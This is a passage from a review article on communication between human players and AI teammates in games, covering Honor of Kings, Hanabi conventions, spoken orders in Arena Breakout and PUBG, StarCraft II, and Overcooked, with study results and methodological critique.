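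Tencent also had a stake in the outcome. The researchers worked at Tencent AI Lab and TiMi L1 Studio, both part of Tencent. The game's operator recruited the participants, and the ethics committee that approved the study belonged to Tencent, although the paper calls it a third party. These ties don't mean the results are wrong. Gao and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, which listed it as a "top 25% paper", but reviewers can judge a method and its write-up without being able to rerun the matches. Repeating the work from scratch would take hundreds of graphics processors, tens of thousands of ordinary processors and the operator's permission. The researchers name the amount of computing needed as an obstacle to reproduction.

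They also planned to use the agents as friendly bots in the game's teaching mode, where the players would be beginners. This test included no beginners. A beginner may not know why anyone would go to the dragon, and would then learn very little from a signal on it. Beginners would presumably also send worse commands, and the agents already rejected more commands from players in the top 30% than from those in the top 1%.

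### A helpful teammate without messages

A year later, Gao and colleagues built agents intended to be better teammates, but without a command channel. Their training method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, rewards an agent for helping a player achieve personal goals, but only to the extent that the player does better than with an ordinary agent. The researchers used a survey of 30 players to choose four goals: getting a high personal score, taking part in team fights, achieving "highlights" such as killing two enemies in quick succession, and collecting resources.

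To measure that improvement, a network first watches a simulated player alongside ordinary WuKong agents, and learns to predict how well that player will do on the four goals from any point in a match. Call this prediction V. The researchers then train the new agent with the same simulated player, and measure what the player actually achieves, G. The agent's contribution is the gain

Δ = G − V.

Suppose a player wants to kill a monster for its reward, worth 1. If the player would have got the reward anyway, V and G are both 1 and the gain is zero. If WuKong would usually have taken the monster first, V might be 0.3, and an agent that leaves the monster to the player then produces a gain of 0.7.

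Training strengthens or weakens each of the agent's actions according to

A + α(Δ − Δ̂),

where A is how much better than expected the action turned out for the team's ordinary rewards, Δ̂ is the average gain from actions that help, and α is the weight on the player's goals, which the researchers set to 2. Subtracting Δ̂ means that an action has to help more than helpful actions usually do before this part of the formula favours it. The researchers also kept half of the training for teams made up only of agents, because practising only with the simulated player had made the agents worse at winning.

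The agent receives a record of what the player has been doing, including position, health and gold, and a network with memory uses it to estimate the player's style and intentions. This communication is implicit, since the agent's inputs include no messages or signals from the player.

Again 15 high-level and 15 general players took part, each as the only human among four agents. They played 20 matches, some with WuKong and some with the new agent, against a team of four WuKong agents and a simulated human. These are the averages per match, with the overall rating again out of 5:

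| | High-level, WuKong | High-level, new agent | General, WuKong | General, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall rating | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

General players with the new agent did better on all four personal goals than high-level players with WuKong. Both groups won slightly less often with the new agent than with WuKong. If each group played 150 matches with each agent, which fits the published percentages, the drop could be due to chance, even when the groups are pooled. It is still probably real, because the new agent also won slightly less often in simulated tests of 10,000 games per agent. Some drop is to be expected when an agent gives up monsters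 and fights for a teammate's benefit.

The gains in the overall ratings were large compared with their 95% intervals, none of which was wider than ±0.35. One player complained that the WuKong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued", while others praised the new agent for providing what they needed. But the researchers had told all the players beforehand that their teammates would help them with their individual goals. WuKong had not been trained to do that, so players may have rated it lower than they would have without the promise.

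These results complicate the case for the command channel, because a large part of what players liked about the trained agents in the earlier test may have been that they paid attention to the player, which doesn't require a readable message. In that test, trained agents that used messages raised the overall rating over silent agents by 1.6 points among general players and 2.0 among high-level players. Here, agents that had learned to be helpful without messages raised it by 1.3 and 1.1. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of the game, opponents and instructions. However, the agents with a channel won more matches than their silent counterparts, while the agents that had learned to be helpful won somewhat fewer.

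An agent without a channel also has to assume what the player wants. The new agent works towards the same four goals for everybody, and a player who only cares about winning has no way to tell it so. Gao and colleagues built a setting that could be used for this, which makes the agent help the player only when the team's prospects are above a chosen threshold and otherwise concentrate on winning. In simulation, the team regained wins as the threshold rose, but the player achieved fewer personal goals. The researchers suggest choosing the threshold to suit the player's preference, which the player could state once before the match.

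## Hanabi: readable hints with hidden meanings

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Most research uses the two-player version. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card added to a stack scores a point, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If a played card doesn't fit its stack, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team has no lives left.

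A hint names one colour or one number and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. With five colours and five numbers, there are ten possible hints, so each carries at most log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, about the same as the League of Legends ping wheel. The rules allow no other messages, and people and agents use the same ten hints.

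Taken literally, a hint states a fact about some cards. Identifying a card fully usually takes two hints, and a team that waited for both would soon run out of hint tokens. Players therefore rely on conventions for reading hints as commands.

### A red card that means "play it now"

Suppose the red stack has only its 1, and Ana sees that Ben's second card is a red 2. It is Ben's only red card, so Ana says "red" and points to it. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. If Ben can see no other red cards apart from the 1 on the stack, nine are unaccounted for, and only the two 2s would fit. Read literally, the hint gives the card a

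2/9 ≈ 22%

chance of fitting, so playing it would be reckless. But if both players treat a colour hint as "play this card now", Ben plays it and the team scores.

If only Ana follows this convention, Ben learns that the card is red, keeps it and discards something else. Ana has wasted a token and the red stack hasn't grown.

The result is worse if only Ben follows the convention. Ana sees that Ben holds the red 5 and says "red" to stop him from discarding it. The hint is true and Ben hears it correctly, but he takes it as a signal to play the card. The card doesn't fit, so the team loses a life and the only red 5, and the best possible score falls from 25 to 24.

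### How much players read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to measure these extra meanings. For every card a player played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, as in the 2/9 example. The convention gap is

average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

If players' choices of hints conveyed nothing beyond the hints' literal content, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be about zero over many games. In 425 games between people on hanab.live, the predicted rate was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%, a gap of 26 percentage points. This doesn't prove that both players had a rule in mind, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

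*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looks for the situations that produced the gap in the same games. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about it, the gap was 41 points, which fits Ana's convention. The paper also describes a subtler habit, which players call the finesse, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one from an agreed position. In 193 cases, straight after a colour hint about one card, someone played another card that had never been hinted at. Those cards should have failed 69.6% of the time, but only 5.7% did. The rules alone would give a newcomer no reason to make such a play.

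These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they are not typical. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,040 older games in which 228 people played with one of three agents that follow rules written by a programmer. The first agent, Outer, gives informative hints. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full does the same but also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard. The table covers only the cards that people played.

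| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Share of hinted cards that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 | 43.5% |

All three agents chose from the same ten hints, and the software picked the agent at random for each game. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the others' did, but they pointed to playable cards less often. When people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 30.8% of the time, against about 8% with the other two. People who played with several agents showed the same pattern, with gaps 16 to 20 points smaller with Outer.

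This is strong evidence that a person can read every word of a partner's hints without understanding the policy behind them. To use a hint well, a person has to know when the partner would give it. The random agents in Honor of Kings had a similar problem, even though their map signals were readable.

People may also have read meanings into the agents' hints that weren't there. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% failed, more than the 72.2% expected if they had read the hints literally. In games between people, such cards failed only 22.3% of the time. Some people playing with agents may have been trying something like a finesse, which the agents had not learned.

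### Private conventions from self-play

An agent that learns by self-play can develop conventions far stranger than the finesse. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so one pair of copies might use a red hint to mean "play your newest card" while another pair uses it to mean "discard your oldest". Both rules can score equally well, just as stepping left or right can work equally well in the kitchen corridor.

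*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero because these private codes clashed. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues trained learning agents with rule-based partners instead, but most still played well only with partners from their training.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collects published average scores for many agents. The three below all learned by self-play or a variant of it. The second version of SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) also learns to predict whether its own cards are playable. The comparison is rough because testing conditions varied.

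| Agent | With a copy of itself | With agents it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

An agent's score with copies of itself barely predicts its scores in the other two columns. Agents can learn to work with unfamiliar agents and still do badly with people, as the second row shows. Other-play did best with people, though each person in that test played only one game with it.

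### Training without private codes

Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed other-play in 2020 to stop agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Write J(π, π) for the average score when an agent with policy π plays with a copy of itself. Ordinary self-play maximizes this number. Other-play instead maximizes

the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ,

where a relabelling swaps things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as red and blue. If "red" means "play your newest card" to the agent but "blue" means that to its relabelled partner, the team loses points, so training discourages the rule.

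A tiny game in Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, shows the arithmetic. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other must name the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. The first player can switch a light on or off for free as a signal, or pay 5 points to show the partner the animal. Two copies that agree on "on means cat" score 10, so self-play learns to use the light. If relabelling flips the light's meaning half the time, signalling averages

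(10 − 10)/2 = 0,

while showing the animal always earns 10 − 5 = 5. Other-play therefore pays the 5 points.

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. A rule such as "any colour hint means play your newest card" treats all colours alike, so agents trained with other-play can still learn it, and a person would find it just as baffling.

Off-belief learning (Hu and colleagues, 2021) goes further. At its first level, the agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys little more than its literal content. Each later level assumes that the partner played like the level below, which lets conventions build up gradually. Fukushima and colleagues measured a gap of 1.6 points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5. The first level is easy to interpret but scores somewhat lower. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models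 of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 21.3 for level 1 and 24.2 for level 4 when agents played with copies of themselves.

Even the highest level makes little use of the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent whose beliefs are based on a fixed earlier policy may be unable to use a hint about one card to convey something about another.

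Language-instructed reinforcement learning chooses a convention instead of trying to avoid them. In Hu and Sadigh's 2023 method, a person writes an instruction such as "if my partner tells me a card's colour, I should play that card". A language model reads it with a description of the situation and estimates how likely each action would be for someone following the instruction. As Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, describe it, these estimates guide a smaller learning agent towards conventions that suit people. In one version, the agent picks the action a with the highest

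Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is its estimate of the future score, p(a) is the language model's probability and λ sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose discarding has an estimated value of 18.1 and playing the hinted card 18.0, but the language model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the instruction adds about 0.22 in favour of playing, which is enough to reverse the choice. It would not be enough if playing the card were likely to cost several points. The instruction mostly decides between conventions that score about equally well, which is where self-play makes an arbitrary choice.

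### What people thought of their partners

Siu and colleagues (2021) expected people to prefer the other-play agent because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners. Each of 29 participants played three games with it and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers varied the order.

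The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though with 29 participants the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, people found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negative about it even when the team scored well.

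The 2025 study from the same laboratory had 241 participants and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers left out the first game of each set. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't reject partners just because they are learned. Other-play got a low rating, although it had the best average score in tests with a mixed group of unfamiliar machine partners.

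This time participants rated SmartBot and other-play similarly. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports their earlier result, but it fits poorly with the clear preference for SmartBot they found in 2021. The 2021 participants tended to rate themselves as experienced, and may have been better at recognizing SmartBot's conventions. Many of them could also compare the two agents directly. Few people in the later study could, because each played with only two of the eight agents.

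People's scores with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random. Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that came after the agent played a card, the available information had already shown that the card was unplayable. People seem to mind moves that make no sense given the available information, perhaps because such moves make them doubt everything else the agent does.

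Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, added a human partner to the comparison. They were testing two new questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on the sense of being a team. Ninety-four students played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 6:

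| | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The students rated Piers surprisingly close to a human partner. On the item closest to predictability, both scored 3.7 and Rainbow scored 2.3. The students learned whether their partner was human before filling in the questionnaires, which may have favoured the human.

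The result is weaker evidence about learned agents in general. Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with others. The students may have rated it low as much for playing badly as for being hard to read. This study also did not include off-belief agents, which did well in the 2025 study.

### Can practice or stated conventions close the gap?

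Two people are unlikely to manage a finesse unless they have learned each other's habits by playing together or agreed on rules beforehand. A defender of learned agents could fairly object that these studies gave people no chance to do either.

The evidence that practice helps people learn an agent's code is weak. In the 2021 study, people scored significantly higher in their second set of games (p = 0.009), but they played that set with a different agent, so they were probably getting better at Hanabi or the software. Within a set, where the partner stayed the same, the improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). Three games are also very few for working out a private convention, and a fair test would need dozens with the same agent.

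The agent could adapt instead. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained a series of conventions, rewarding each new one for scoring well with itself and penalizing it for scoring well with the most compatible earlier one. They then trained a single agent on all of them. People playing Overcooked scored higher with this agent than with a self-play agent and thought better of it, but the researchers didn't test it with people in Hanabi.

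The case for stating conventions is stronger. The hanab.live players manage the finesse because their community has written it down, though some of their success may come from keen players seeking out such a community. Hu and Sadigh tested the idea more directly and found that people coordinated significantly better with their Hanabi agent when they knew the instruction used to train it, a sentence that explained what a hint meant.

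Developers can also train agents to follow conventions that people already use. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives them a small set of human games that follow the H-Group conventions, which are techniques popular on hanab.live. It tests their agents in 1,000 games with stand-ins built from human play. The organizers keep the stand-ins on their own server so that nobody can train against them. This makes testing cheap, but the stand-ins may miss the subtlest conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human players kept the common conventions and lost those that only people used. An agent that does well in this challenge could also confuse a beginner who doesn't know the H-Group conventions.

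Language models have read a great deal about how people play, but they can still interpret the same signal differently. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 on Hanabi, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. Teams of two different models scored between the two models' own results instead of collapsing as mixed teams of self-play agents do. But when Hayler and colleagues tested the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually means cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally means dog. Most failures in a small version of Hanabi also came from mismatched assumptions. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving it did not, which is how Ben lost the red 5.

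More capable models don't reliably do better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol pays to show the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Shared written principles helped more. Hayler and colleagues gave both players a short text telling them to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. This reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the models then kept choosing the safe option even in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played. These tests involved no people, so they show only that a stated rule can help two AI players.

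## Arena Breakout: a command wheel against spoken orders

Most shooters limit what a person can tell an AI teammate to a few hotkeys or a command wheel, a ring of options such as "attack", "defend" and "retreat". A player who picks "defend" can't say which building to defend. The rules of these games don't forbid saying more, unlike the rules of Hanabi, where players convey extra meaning through ten hints because they aren't allowed to say anything else.

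Tencent's F.A.C.U.L. (FPS AI Companion who Understands Language) replaces the wheel with speech. It runs in Arena Breakout: Infinite, a tactical shooter in which players collect valuable gear and try to leave the map alive. The player speaks an order into a microphone, and the agent acts on it and answers aloud.

### From a sentence to an action

Wei and colleagues use the order "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot" as an example. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. BERT-FID, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it, then splits the sentence in two. For each half it picks an intent from 25 categories, finds the words that name a target and works out who should act:

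| | "Hold position at the red door" | "I will grab the loot" |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Move | Move |
| Target | Red door | Loot |
| Who acts | Not stated | The player |

The player will fetch the loot, so the agent's only job is to move to the red door. But the system has turned "hold position" into "move", so whether the agent stays at the door depends on its default behavior on arrival. The system uses the second half of the sentence only to rule out the loot as the agent's job. A human teammate would probably also hear it as the reason for the order, and guard the door because the player is about to be busy and exposed.

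BERT-FID also gives a confidence score. If the score is high, the system carries out the order directly. If it is low, a larger language model interprets the order again. The larger model is meant for orders that need context or inference, such as "Go to the place I just asked you to go".

The test only works if BERT-FID is unsure when it ought to be, and classifiers are often confident about sentences unlike any they have learned. Wei and colleagues therefore trained it on two kinds of order. On orders it should handle, they penalized wrong answers, with extra weight on rare categories. On orders outside its range, they rewarded uncertainty. Training minimizes

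(error on supported orders) − λ × (average H on unsupported orders),

where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the model's answer, which is highest when the probabilities p are spread evenly, and λ sets how much this part counts. For example, the model can choose between throwing a grenade, smoke, food and water. For a clear request for smoke, it should put nearly all the probability on smoke. For "throw them off our trail", it should give each item about 25%, which leaves no answer with high confidence.

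The larger model has 1.5 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as BERT-FID, and the researchers trained it further on orders from shooter games. It writes a few lines of Python that call ready-made functions such as "move", "attack" and "open door". Because a program can contain loops, the agent can obey an order to squat and stand up ten times.

To find the red door, the system compares the player's words with the text labels developers gave to objects on the map. If no label matches well enough, it compares the words with pictures of the objects. It then ranks the candidates by their distance and direction from the player, so a nearby door in the right direction can rank above a better match across the map. For "the red sofa on the first floor of the motel", it finds the floor first and searches for the sofa from there.

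Finally, a behaviour tree carries out the order. The tree is a set of prewritten rules that check the situation and choose the agent's next step.

### What speech adds to the wheel

Although the player can say anything, the agent can only do what the behaviour tree contains. Wei and colleagues give the example of a player who asks for a countdown. The agent has to refuse because the tree has no countdown function, even though counting backwards is easy for a program that can already produce speech.

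Spoken orders gain most of their expressiveness from targets and combinations. The 25 intents carry at most log2(25) ≈ 4.6 bits, only 1.6 more than an eight-option wheel. If the player can also name any of, say, 500 objects (an invented number), the target adds up to log2(500) ≈ 9.0 bits. Joining two such orders, as in "Move to the green car, and then come back", can double the total. These are upper limits, since many orders need no target and many combinations make no sense.

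The targets depend on the developers' labels. When Wei and colleagues tested the search on its own, a general image-matching model scored 0.43 out of 1 for its five best candidates. Training the model on the game's own objects raised this to 0.79. Comparing words with the labels alone scored 0.89, and the combined method scored 0.91. Most of the system's apparent ability to see the world therefore comes from a well-labelled map. It struggles to find "the second window from the left on the second floor", which a person could easily point out.

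Combining steps can also make orders harder to troubleshoot. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test in which 24 people played IF:CARGO, writing rules that the software turned into exact commands for robots. Players found mistakes harder to diagnose when commands repeated, involved several robots or took priority over each other. Even when every rule was valid, the robots could still do something the player hadn't expected.

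In F.A.C.U.L., the agent can say yes or no to an order, which the map signals in Honor of Kings don't allow. It accepts with "Copy that" or "Roger that", and it can give a reason when it refuses. Asked for an expensive key, it replies that it can't afford one. But "Roger that" doesn't repeat the target, so if the search returns the wrong door, the player hears the same answer and discovers the mistake by watching where the agent goes.

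### How often the agent gets it right

Wei and colleagues collected 2,550 orders from 100 sessions of live play. Players marked each result with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at least two experienced players corrected the failures. The researchers then compared three versions of the complete system:

| Version | Accuracy | Average delay | Orders handled per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-FID and text labels only | 73.9% | 599 ms | 2,050 |
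| F.A.C.U.L. | 87.2% | 613 ms | 916 |
| Larger model and picture search for every order | 89.2% | 614 ms | 210 |

The versions differ greatly in how many players a server can support, but hardly at all in how long each player waits. With the most expensive version, a player would wait one millisecond longer and be understood slightly more often. The confidence test therefore mostly saves money for the company running the servers. The researchers estimate that it cuts the cost of running the models by 77%, which seems worth losing two percentage points of accuracy.

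The delay is within the 100 to 800 milliseconds that they consider acceptable in a shooter, but the figure seems to cover only the four models that interpret the order and find the object. Speech recognition and the walk to the red door would therefore add to the delay.

At about 25 orders per session, 87.2% accuracy means roughly three mistakes per session. Most of them probably come from orders that BERT-FID misinterpreted with high confidence. In a test of interpretation alone, adding the larger model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, or about 349 more correct orders, although it handled only 402. So most of the orders that the confidence test passed on were ones BERT-FID would have got wrong. But about 291 orders were still misinterpreted, and at most 53 of those were among the 402, so BERT-FID got at least 238 wrong with high confidence. In a match, the agent would probably answer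 such an order with "Copy that" and then do the wrong thing.

The accuracy figures are also somewhat biased in the system's favor. When a player gave a thumbs-up, the software stored the system's own output as the correct answer, so a rival system that chose a different but equally good action could be marked wrong. Players may also have stopped asking for things they knew the agent couldn't do.

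### What players preferred

Wei and colleagues asked 24 regular players to choose among playing with F.A.C.U.L., with randomly matched people, with AI teammates controlled by a command wheel, and alone. The questions covered enjoyment, help in winning, interaction, accuracy in carrying out commands, efficiency and casual play.

Players favoured F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, accuracy and efficiency, and overwhelmingly for casual play. F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates were the most popular choices for enjoyment and for help in winning. The command wheel came last on most questions. It makes sense that an AI teammate beat people at carrying out commands, because strangers in this game often have their own plans and no obligation to drop them.

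The researchers chose frequent players who had already used F.A.C.U.L., so participants knew all four options, but this probably left out people who had tried the system once and given up. The answers are also only preferences, and don't show whether players won more matches or survived longer with spoken orders than with the wheel.

Even a large difference in win rates would be hard to interpret, because three things changed at once. Players spoke instead of using a menu, they could name exact targets, and the agent replied aloud. Any of these might explain why players disliked the wheel. Many games let players point at an object, so a fairer comparison would let them look at the red door and choose "hold" from a wheel, with the agent still replying aloud. I expect this wheel would close much of the gap for objects in view. Speech would keep its advantage for places the player can't see,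 such as a motel on the other side of the map.

### Discussing strategy in StarCraft II

Spoken orders can also set a general strategy and leave the details to software. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does this for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Before the match, the player talks to a language model about how to play. During the match, the player might say "I want to play a sky army style", and the model suggests suitable flying units. If the player agrees, the system adjusts a behaviour tree, which then builds and commands accordingly. The player can still control everything with mouse and keyboard.

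Twelve people each played three games with the assistant and three without it, against the game's built-in "Very Hard" opponent. The researchers rated how well the system followed instructions, and the players rated how helpful it was, both from 1 to 5:

| Players | Wins without | Wins with | Followed instructions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 novices | 0% | 42% | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 4 intermediate | 58% | 75% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
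| 4 experts | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Each percentage represents only 12 games. The novices went from no wins to five, which would be unlikely by chance if the games were independent (p ≈ 0.04), but four people played all of them. The intermediate players went from seven wins to nine, which could easily be luck, and the experts had no room to improve.

The novices' wins don't show that talking helped, because the assistant also played part of the game for them. A behaviour tree that builds a sensible army without instructions from the player might have won just as often. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues would have needed a third condition with the same tree and no conversation.

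The limits of F.A.C.U.L. may explain the experts' low ratings. A novice who asks for flying units is happy with any reasonable version of that plan, but an expert may want a particular attack at a particular moment. If the tree has no setting for that attack, a better language model won't help. Ma and colleagues also suggest that expert strategies may be too sophisticated for the system.

### Commanding, discussing and delegating

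*What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) mainly examines how much of the work players want to hand over to a companion. In its virtual-reality puzzle, a door opens once each of five coloured stones is on the circle of the same colour. Twenty-four people played it in four ways, in varying order. They played alone, gave the companion spoken commands, agreed on a plan with it and carried it out together, or watched it solve the whole puzzle.

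| | Alone | Commanding | Discussing | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 20 | 7.23 | 5.59 | 5.06 | 3.69 |
| Player experience (higher is better) | 5.47 | 6.16 | 5.89 | 2.61 |
| Players who liked it best | 3 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Players found delegating the least work and by far the least fun. Compared with playing alone, commanding significantly lowered workload and improved the experience. Discussing also lowered workload, but its improvement in experience was not significant. Commanding and discussing did not differ significantly on either measure, and players were almost evenly split between them.

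Discussion spared players some of the planning but added conversation and waiting. The companion took about 3 to 5 seconds to respond in discussions and 1 to 3 seconds after commands, and such delays matter more in faster games like Overcooked. One player complained, "I could have finished the game if there was no discussion." The puzzle was easy enough to solve alone, so a plan from the companion was worth little. A harder puzzle or a faster model could well make discussion more worthwhile.

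The result for delegating is weaker evidence for a command channel than it appears, because players in that condition had nothing to do as well as no way to give orders. A better test of whether people miss the channel itself would have had the companion move some stones on its own initiative while the player moved the others. One participant complained that the companion had moved a stone into their way. This happened even though the two could talk, and it shows what might go wrong without coordination.

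The study also doesn't show that players need open language. The companion could only walk somewhere or push a stone, and solving the puzzle takes five useful orders, one per stone, so five buttons would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a scripted companion could have carried out the same commands. The small vocabulary did make the companion reliable. In a pilot with ten people, it correctly carried out 46 of 48 commands (96%) at the first attempt, compared with 87.2% for F.A.C.U.L. in a far more complicated world. Its instructions also told it to ask a question when a command was unclear, and the example replies name the target, as in "Moving to the Red Stone," so a player who hears the wrong colour can object before the stone moves.

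### What commercial teammates accept

Game companies are now building teammates that players can talk to more freely. Insider Gaming saw F.A.C.U.L. at the Gamescom trade fair in August 2024, before it was in the game, and compared it to the command system in the decades-old SOCOM shooters. In Ubisoft's research prototype Teammates, players talk to AI squadmates through Google's Gemini model, according to *Ubisoft Built AI Squadmates That Listen*. Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026) reported that Ubisoft announced in November 2026 that it had turned the Teammates team into a subsidiary called Motherbrain. Motherbrain's plans include characters with memory.

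KRAFTON has explained more about how its AI teammate, PUBG Ally, handles orders. Ally joined players of the shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds in a two-week public beta in June 2026. According to Edaily, it accepts speech and text, including slang, map locations and casual conversation. Players could speak English, Korean or Chinese.

As in F.A.C.U.L., players can phrase an order however they like, but Ally can only carry it out through actions the game already allows. KRAFTON's developers told NVIDIA, which supplied some of the models, that they restricted Ally to one map and one two-player mode. They also sorted items into those Ally can use, those it can only recognize and those that don't exist in the mode. A language model with 2 billion parameters interprets what the player wants, and a behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat.

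Ally's memory also lets players give standing orders. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and Ally kept finding the weapon in later matches without a reminder. A command in Honor of Kings expires after 20 seconds, but a standing order can stay in effect after the player no longer needs it, and the player then has to remember to cancel it.

Splitting the work between two systems also risks a mismatch between what the teammate says and what it does. The language model might generate a promise to revive the player just as the behaviour tree makes the teammate take cover from gunfire. KRAFTON's head of AI called preventing such conflicts the hardest technical problem, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. The developers' automated tests check for them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* recommends similar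 tests, since a game has to distinguish what a character has promised from the actions the engine has accepted.

Ally also collects items, fights and chooses routes without orders. This makes it more useful, but as with the Honor of Kings agents, we can't judge how well it obeys orders without knowing how often it does the same things unasked.

KRAFTON had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions. The team first scored each version with a weighted sum of dialogue and action measures, but the testers ranked the versions quite differently. The developers then repeatedly adjusted the weights to match what players valued. *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026) listed a talk by KRAFTON's Hyunseung Kim for 10 November on the lessons from testing and live use. The accounts of the beta describe what players liked about Ally but don't compare it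 with the same teammate controlled by a command wheel.

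## Overcooked: when talking helps and when it costs

In Overcooked, the cooking game that Sheng and Paleja used to test coordination without messages, cooks share a cramped kitchen and try to serve as many orders as possible before time runs out. In the versions researchers use, the kitchen is a grid. At each step a cook moves one square, waits, or interacts with something nearby, such as a pot or a chopping board. Two cooks can't stand on the same square, so partners lose time when they block each other or fetch the same onion. The game is still a common test of how well agents work with people. For *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six agents and rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way."

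Messages are harder to justify in Overcooked than in Honor of Kings or Arena Breakout. Cooks act about three to five times a second, so a player who takes two seconds to send a message gives up six to ten moves. Both cooks can also see the whole kitchen, including each other's position and what each is carrying, so a message is only worth sending if it contains information the partner couldn't easily have seen.

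### An agent fast enough to take orders

The language models of 2023 could understand an order such as "one more", but the better ones took several seconds to act on it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) addressed this delay by dividing their agent into three parts in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*. Players could speak to the agent during the game, or pause and type.

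The slow part, GPT-3.5, works out what the player means. For example, it turns "Cook the first soup on the orders" into the name of a particular soup. It also writes replies and periodically checks whether the agent has finished the job. The fast part, a smaller Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, picks the next macro action, a high-level step such as "chop lettuce", from a set of 21. A script then plans a path and makes the individual moves.

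Both models receive a new order at the same time. The fast model works from the player's literal words until the slow model's interpretation is ready, then switches to that. After the slow model judges the order complete, the fast model works from the slow model's chat messages, which helps keep the agent's actions consistent with what it has told the player.

For each macro action a that is possible in situation s, the agent calculates

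log U(a|s) = log P(a|s) + α V(a|s),

ignoring a constant, and takes the action with the highest U. P is the probability the fast model gives to the action. V is a value the researchers fixed in advance, according to how much the action contributes to the score. The weight α is small while an order is unfinished and larger once it is done.

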